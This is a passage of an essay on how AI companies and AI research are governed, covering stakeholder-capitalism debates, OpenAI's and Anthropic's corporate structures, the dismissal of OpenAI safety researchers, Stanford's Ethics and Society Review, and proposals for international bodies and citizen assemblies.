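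O'Mara concludes that reform will more likely come from popular politics and regulation, as it did in the age of railways and steel. Her history gives good reason to distrust even sincere mission statements, but it is weaker evidence that regulation works better, because she describes what lightly regulated firms did without comparing them to heavily regulated ones.

Colin Mayer (2023), an emeritus professor of management at Oxford, accepts in *Are Moral Firms Committed Firms?* that regulation is necessary, but cites the financial crisis, the Volkswagen emissions scandal and the opioid epidemic as cases in which it failed. Some companies will look for ways around the rules, and global companies can outgrow national regulators. He also thinks Henderson should explain why the firms she admires today won't cause scandals later. Mayer wants companies to profit from solving problems without creating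 new ones for others. He would change corporate law so that every company must state a purpose and can commit itself to putting other people's interests ahead of its shareholders'. This change in the law would cover decisions that no regulator foresaw, but somebody would still have to judge whether a company had kept to its purpose.

### Who holds managers to account?

The law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita make this difficulty their main objection in *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020). If managers answer to everybody, they can defend almost any decision by naming a group it helps. Shareholders lose some control over managers, and workers and the public gain none. Bebchuk and Tallarita also fear that corporate promises will weaken the demand for laws that would protect people properly. Mayer cites their work when he concedes that some executives may have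 embraced purpose to avoid regulation.

Saura Masconale and Simone Sepe worry about powerful shareholders rather than unaccountable managers. In *Economic and Political Objections to “Moral Capitalism”* (2025), they argue that large investors can use companies to impose moral views without going through democratic politics, a practice they call "market vigilantism". Friedman made a similar complaint about activist shareholders in 1970.

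Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware's Supreme Court, would narrow managers' discretion. Strine (2022) proposes that companies concentrate on how their own conduct affects workers, consumers, communities and the environment, and leave most contested political questions to individuals. A manager would then answer for the company's wages and emissions, but would not be free to spend its money on whatever cause he favoured. Strine's limit and Henderson's audited measures together partly answer the charge that stakeholder duties are too vague to enforce, but they don't give workers or the public any power to remove a manager who ignores those duties. The limit also excludes much less for an AI company, because its own products may affect jobs and security almost everywhere.

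Both sides may be wrong to look for one answer for every company. In a legal study, Lund (2023) suggests that the corporate purpose that most improves welfare could change with economic conditions. Henderson (2024) likewise allows in *Moral Firms and the Future of Capitalism* that maximising investors' returns might once have been appropriate.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic are set up

Henderson, Mayer and O'Mara published their essays before OpenAI and Anthropic took their present form, so applying the dispute to these companies goes beyond what they wrote. Each company is a public benefit corporation with a separate body meant to protect its mission, and each is preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026 (Wheatley 2026, *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork*), and Anthropic published its filing in October.

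Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a duty to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a stated public purpose. That purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Anthropic says this duty gives its board "legal latitude" to weigh wider effects in decisions such as whether to deploy a system. This latitude allows the board to put safety ahead of profit but doesn't specify when it should. Anthropic did not think this was enough, so it added a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees should have no financial stake in the company and can generally elect a majority of its directors.

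The founders will also have a great deal of power after the listing. A company belonging to the seven co-founders will hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Other employees will receive special shares that vote on a few matters. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the arrangement with those of earlier technology founders. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Shortly before the filing, loops (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that outsiders also can't read the agreement that governs the trust.

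At OpenAI, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation controls the public benefit corporation, which has the same general duty to balance interests. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026), campaigner Catherine Bracy says a special share secures this control, so the foundation could sell its entire 26% stake and still control the board. The arrangement also depends on an October 2025 agreement with state attorneys general. One critic told Fortune (2026) that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked them to modify the agreement if the structure hurt its share price.

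Unlike Anthropic's trustees, the foundation has an enormous financial interest in the company it oversees. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) gives the value of that interest at the end of 2025. The foundation made about $41 million in grants that year, but the restructuring was only two months old when the year ended, so the grants are a poor guide to its later giving. A charity with most of its wealth in one company still has the same reason to care about the share price that O'Mara sees in employees with stock. Selling the stake while keeping control would reduce that conflict of interest.

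Friedman's complaint that managers spend other people's money is weak here. Anyone who buys Anthropic shares can read beforehand that the board will weigh other interests, much as donors to a hospital know that it won't maximise profit. His democratic objection is harder to answer, because founders, trustees and foundation directors will decide what benefits humanity, and the public elects none of them. Friedman worried little about sole owners pursuing their own causes, partly because they seldom had monopoly power. That reason is much weaker for companies whose models hundreds of millions of people use.

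Both companies have adopted a version of the trust or foundation control that Henderson recommends, and Anthropic has combined it with the founder control that O'Mara criticises. Founders with strong control could protect an expensive safety decision from impatient investors, but fewer people could correct them if they misjudged the risks. Neither arrangement protects a company from its competitors. On Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic will not act alone to control the pace of frontier AI development and thinks the whole industry would have to take part. Henderson expects purposeful firms to want rules that bind their rivals, and here even a sincere firm may need such rules before it does what it thinks is right.

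### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press (October 2026) reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found breaches of its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

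The case gives only limited support to O'Mara's claim that stock keeps employees quiet. On the researchers' account, these three spoke out, and they lost their jobs. On OpenAI's account, the company was enforcing confidentiality rules and the case has nothing to do with activism. O'Mara's argument applies more directly to the colleagues who stayed. Employees who hold stock in a company about to go public have a lot to lose from an open quarrel, although the reported facts don't show whether this influenced anyone.

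The dockworkers also risked their pay and jobs, as Levi notes in *An Expanded Community Of Fate*, but they acted together through their unions. An employer can replace three researchers much more easily than all the workers on a waterfront. Anthropic's special employee shares carry a formal vote, but only on limited matters, and outside contractors and users get no vote.

The dismissals also complicate O'Mara's preference for regulation. Regulators and outside evaluators depend on people inside AI companies for much of what they learn about unreleased models. A company needs to protect some secrets, but public rules will be harder to enforce if its researchers become afraid to discuss risks with outsiders.

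## How should technological change be governed?

No government can watch everybody, so most public rules depend on people following them willingly. Levi's early work asked why people pay taxes and accept conscription, and *Trustworthy Government* (Levi, 2022) gives a general answer. People comply more readily when a government delivers what it promised, follows fair procedures and can catch those who cheat. Their cooperation helps the government perform better, which gives them more reason to trust it. Levi calls this a virtuous circle and warns that it can also reverse.

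Levi prefers to measure trust by what people do, because survey answers about "government" often reflect feelings about whoever is in office. Much of her recent evidence comes from the COVID-19 pandemic, when people with more confidence in an agency were more likely to follow its advice. As a member of a National Academies advisory network, she noticed that many public health experts at first expected one message from the top to work for everyone. But different groups needed to hear from different people, such as their own doctors or religious leaders.

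Levi therefore gives government two equally important tasks, making policy and involving citizens in solving problems. She doubts that experts can forecast complex problems well enough to govern alone, but she adds that too little trust in experts can lead to deaths, as it did with vaccines. She also admits that involving communities has drawbacks. When American governments handed some welfare and education work to religious groups and nonprofits, some people were happier, but disparities grew and overall standards fell.

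Levi doesn't discuss AI in that essay. Applied to AI, her argument implies that a technically excellent rule may fail if the people it affects think it unfair or had no say in it. The comparison with vaccines is limited, because a vaccination campaign needs millions of people to cooperate, whereas a rule about training the largest AI models binds a handful of companies, and a government could enforce it against them without much goodwill. Public consent would still matter, because legislators need support to pass and keep such a rule over the companies' objections. Rules for academic researchers would depend more on willing cooperation, as vaccination does, because nobody can supervise every design decision in thousands of projects.

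### The Ethics and Society Review

In 2020, Levi helped found the Ethics and Society Review (ESR) at Stanford for those researchers. The process withholds grant money until a research team has addressed the risks its project poses to society. Her co-founders were the philosopher Debra Satz, the bioethicist David Magnus and the computer scientist Michael Bernstein, with whom she had written about piecework.

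American universities already had ethics boards, known as Institutional Review Boards (IRBs), which grew out of scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiment. They protect the people who take part in a study. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) point out in *ESR* that, under federal rules, the boards should not consider the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". Many boards also decline to review a project that studies an algorithm rather than people. A team could therefore build a face recognition system without a board's approval, even if the system would help a dictatorship find dissidents.

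In Stanford University's *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*, Bernstein recalls that the idea for the ESR came from an email Satz wrote to colleagues about a rejected grant, in which she remarked that IRBs considered risks to human subjects but not to human society. Bernstein saw that AI researchers could usually avoid IRBs but still needed funding. The founders took the plan to Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which agreed to make the review a condition of its grants.

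Applicants attach to their proposal a statement that is usually a page or more. They first describe the project's risks to society as a whole, to particular groups and to the rest of the world. They then set out principles that anyone in their field should follow to reduce those risks, and explain how their own design applies them. The founders added this second part because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

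HAI judges the scientific merit of proposals and sends those it would like to fund to the ESR. At least two professors on the ESR's panel read each one, one who knows the general field and one with a different perspective. They write comments and score their concern from 1 to 5. The chairs use the scores, which the researchers don't see, to help choose the proposals that the whole panel should discuss. The panel clears some projects at once and asks other teams to reply to its comments. The chairs handle this correspondence so that panellists, whose first comments are anonymous, don't have to argue openly with colleagues. Afterwards, the ESR sends HAI its recommendation and HAI can release the money. The panel may recommend against a grant as a last resort, but HAI makes the final decision.

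Levi told Stanford University that this is "more of a collaborative than a compliance model". It resembles her account of government because researchers get a hearing and some help, and those who refuse to engage can face sanctions.

In one of the first projects, six professors wanted to build AI tutors for schools. The panel asked whether schools would use the tutors to replace teachers, and which students the training data would represent. It also worried that a system rewarded for keeping students engaged would focus on those who were easiest to keep and neglect poorer students, who drop out more often. The team promised to design for a classroom with a teacher present, test the system on diverse groups and consult experts on educational equity. These commitments were specific, but the first would not bind a school district that later used the software to save on salaries.

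The other team was developing sensors to detect stress at work. In its statement, the team recognised that oppressive employers might misuse them, but offered little more than a promise to take privacy seriously. After a meeting with a chair, the researchers explained how they would protect their data, but they still didn't say what would happen once a company sold the product. They finally agreed to describe the privacy features, and why they mattered, in every paper from the project. The panel accepted this as proportionate to the risk, but an employer who wanted to monitor anxious staff could ignore the papers.

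### What the evaluation found

In its first year the ESR reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for smaller seed grants. It sent back all six large proposals and ten of the seed proposals (29%) for at least one exchange, and eventually supported every project. Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers on the seed grants and received answers from 23 of the 35 projects. Of those who responded, 58% said the ESR had influenced their project's design. All were willing to go through it again, though 37% of those whose proposals had passed without an exchange would do so only if a funder required it.

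Interviews with researchers from 15 projects suggested that the review had a more modest effect. Four people could name a specific change, and one of them was thinking of redesigning a project on well-being in buildings to focus on privacy. Six others had barely begun their work but expected the review to influence it. The panel was better at finding problems than at solving them. It identified a new risk in 26 of the 35 seed projects but suggested ways to reduce risks in only six. One medical researcher complained that it gave no help with the hard part, judging whether a project's benefits outweighed its harms.

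This is reasonable evidence that researchers can tolerate such a review, and that it makes some of them think about problems they would otherwise have missed. It is much weaker evidence that the review prevents harm. Bernstein and colleagues had no comparison group and did not measure anyone's attitudes beforehand, and a few participants had applied partly because they liked the idea of the ESR. Every respondent had also won the panel's support, which probably made their answers more favorable. The survey left out the large grants, even though the panel had sent back all of them. And although 73% of respondents agreed that the review made public criticism less likely, that is a benefit to the researchers and does not show that their projects became safer.

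By November 2024 the ESR had reviewed over 160 proposals from more than 250 researchers, covering over $67 million in research funds. Stanford HAI (2024) reports these figures in a letter to the National Science Foundation, which Levi signed as a faculty co-chair of the ESR. The most common risks were bias (in 80% of projects), deliberate misuse (61%) and worsened inequities (60%), followed by loss of privacy (45%) and errors by the AI tool (34%). The percentages measure how often a risk came up in the reviews, not how likely or serious it was. They also depend on what Stanford academics proposed to build and which risks the panel knew to look for. The letter lists seven risks, with no separate category for AI systems that pursue goals their developers never intended. According to the letter, the list is expected to become outdated as AI research changes.

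The letter also describes a case where the process worked unusually well. Researchers planned an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. While reading the examples in the ESR's instructions, they realised that somebody could use it to design poisons. They offered to publicise the tool's proper uses and monitor how people used it, but the panel wanted stronger protection. The team consulted federal policymakers, companies and other scientists, decided that the existing guidance was inadequate, and returned to the ESR for more help. The ESR then began to develop a framework for dealing with misuse of AI in biomedicine. The researchers kept working on the problem voluntarily, as Levi hopes fair institutions will encourage people to do.

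### Would the promises last?

Other reviewers have had less success in changing AI research. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) studied papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference whose reviewers can flag ethical concerns. They compared versions of 446 flagged papers that did not appear at the conference but were later resubmitted or posted elsewhere. They found no change related to the concern in 217 papers, and mainly changes in how the concern was written about in another 153. Only 76 (17%) had changed the methods or procedures in question. Researchers often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after rejection.

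That 17% isn't directly comparable with the ESR's 58%, because Nishi and colleagues compared documents, while the ESR's evaluators asked people for their opinions. The conference sample also leaves out accepted papers and any projects that researchers abandoned because of a flag. Still, the study supports two of the ESR's design choices. Nishi and colleagues recommend earlier review because conference reviewers usually see a project after the researchers have collected their data and run their experiments. The ESR's panel reviews projects before they receive funding, when changes are easier to make.

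But the ESR also loses most of its leverage once HAI has paid, so researchers could forget their promises, as the rejected researchers did. Bernstein and colleagues planned to ask for an update in each project's annual report to the funder. A better test would compare the original commitments with the papers and software that the projects produced, as Nishi and colleagues did for the conference. With more than 160 proposals on file by 2024, the ESR should have enough material for this comparison.

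Expanding the review would be difficult. Magnus told Stanford University that handling 400 or 4,000 proposals would be quite different from handling 40. Staff could screen out low-risk proposals, which Bernstein and colleagues think would roughly halve the professors' work. It is also unclear how active the ESR is now. Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*, an undated description from its ethics centre, presents the programme as ongoing but gives no recent number of reviews.

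The biggest limitation is that companies build the most powerful AI systems, and they don't need Stanford's grants. Bernstein and colleagues respond to the worry that the ESR threatens academic freedom by saying that researchers who dislike it can find money elsewhere. This is a fair reply, but it also means that anyone determined to avoid the review can do so. They suggest that companies could attach a similar review to hiring decisions, and report some interest from industry. But a company's panel would face the usual problem of self-regulation, because it would advise executives who also want the product to succeed, whereas HAI has no product to sell.

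### Proposals for international bodies

Levi has also worked on rules that would apply to companies. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart et al., 2023) proposes four international bodies and assesses each one. Levi is one of eleven authors, several of whom worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, so the paper is a poor guide to her own wider framework.

| Proposed body | Main task | Main doubts |
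|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build scientific agreement about AI's risks and opportunities, as the UN's climate panel does for climate change | Little research to draw on; governments may politicise it |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance | AI may change faster than countries can agree on standards; some may not join |
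| Frontier AI Collaborative | Give underserved societies access to advanced AI through a public-private partnership | Access may achieve little without education and infrastructure; dangerous technology may spread |
| AI Safety Project | Bring leading researchers together to work on technical safety, on the model of the physics laboratory CERN | Companies may refuse access to their models; safety researchers may leave the companies that need them |

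Three of these had partial counterparts by early 2025, judging by the account in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025). The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, which came out of the summits that began at Bletchley Park in 2023, does part of the proposed commission's job. Britain, the United States and other countries had set up AI safety institutes, which do some of the work of the Safety Project but belong to national governments. The summits also persuaded leading companies to make voluntary promises of safety frameworks, which is a small part of what a governance organisation would do.

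Ho and colleagues face the same conflict Levi found in domestic policy. A body with many member countries has a better claim to speak for the world but takes longer to agree, so they suggest that smaller groups of countries may have to deal with urgent risks first. People in the countries left out would then live under rules they had no part in making.

### Citizens and algorithms

Carugati has looked for ways to give ordinary people a direct say. In *A Council of Citizens Should Regulate Algorithms*, she took up OpenAI's suggestion that outside bodies should audit the social effects of algorithms (Carugati, 2020). She argued that an algorithm optimises for a given outcome, but public policy involves trade-offs that leave some groups worse off, so many different people should be heard before anyone settles those trade-offs. Her book with Levi also briefly defends a citizens' council for algorithms.

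Carugati and the media scholar Nathan Schneider have since searched history for models. *Governance Archaeology* (Carugati and Schneider 2023) describes a database of past self-government that so far covers over 100 communities and about 450 institutions. During the California Gold Rush, miners far from any effective government made and enforced their own rules about mining claims. Athenian courts used elaborate procedures to make each jury resemble the eligible citizens as a whole. Large assemblies appear in the data almost as often as small councils, so Carugati and Schneider doubt that ignorance or apathy must defeat self-government in big societies. The database is an unfinished sample, though, and a count of institutions doesn't show how well they worked. Carugati and Schneider also warn that collective government is not necessarily good government, and that assemblies have often disguised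 subordination.

They want to widen the choice of models rather than recommend one. They suggest, for example, that assemblies chosen by lot, which some countries have used for climate policy, could govern digital algorithms. They hope to use the database to add options to CommunityRule, a web tool that helps mutual-aid groups and software developers write rules for themselves. They also commissioned artists, whose work appeared at a United Nations internet forum in Poland in 2021, according to the University of Colorado Boulder (2025). Neither the tool nor the art gives citizens any authority over a large company.

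Ugur Aytac, a political theorist at Utrecht University, offers a more detailed plan in *Big Tech, Algorithmic Power, and Democratic Control*. He proposes boards of randomly chosen citizens inside the largest social media and search companies to supervise the algorithms that decide what users see. The boards would hear arguments from opposing sides and recruit their own experts to change the system. Aytac prefers this to ordinary regulation because a government that controlled the algorithms could also abuse them. He limits each board to a single issue because people without specialist training could not master everything a platform does.

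One objection is that such bodies would be too slow. Citizens need time to study a technical subject, and an AI company might release a new model before they had finished. This is a good reason not to ask an assembly whether a particular model is safe enough to release next week. Speed matters less for questions that recur with every model, such as whether an employer may dismiss people on a computer's recommendation. Citizens could settle the principle, and a regulator with technical staff could apply it quickly.

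Their lack of power is harder to overcome. Aytac points out that existing proposals for social media councils rely on companies to comply voluntarily, but he would make his boards' decisions binding. He accepts that this makes his plan more utopian. A legislature would have to impose the boards on some of the world's richest companies, which would require the kind of political opening that Levi's theory of change describes. The Athenian assembly didn't have this problem, because it was the government. A closer parallel may be the Kuba Kingdom of Central Africa, which is also in Carugati and Schneider's database. Its people governed their own villages collectively, while nobles and kings ruled everything above them.
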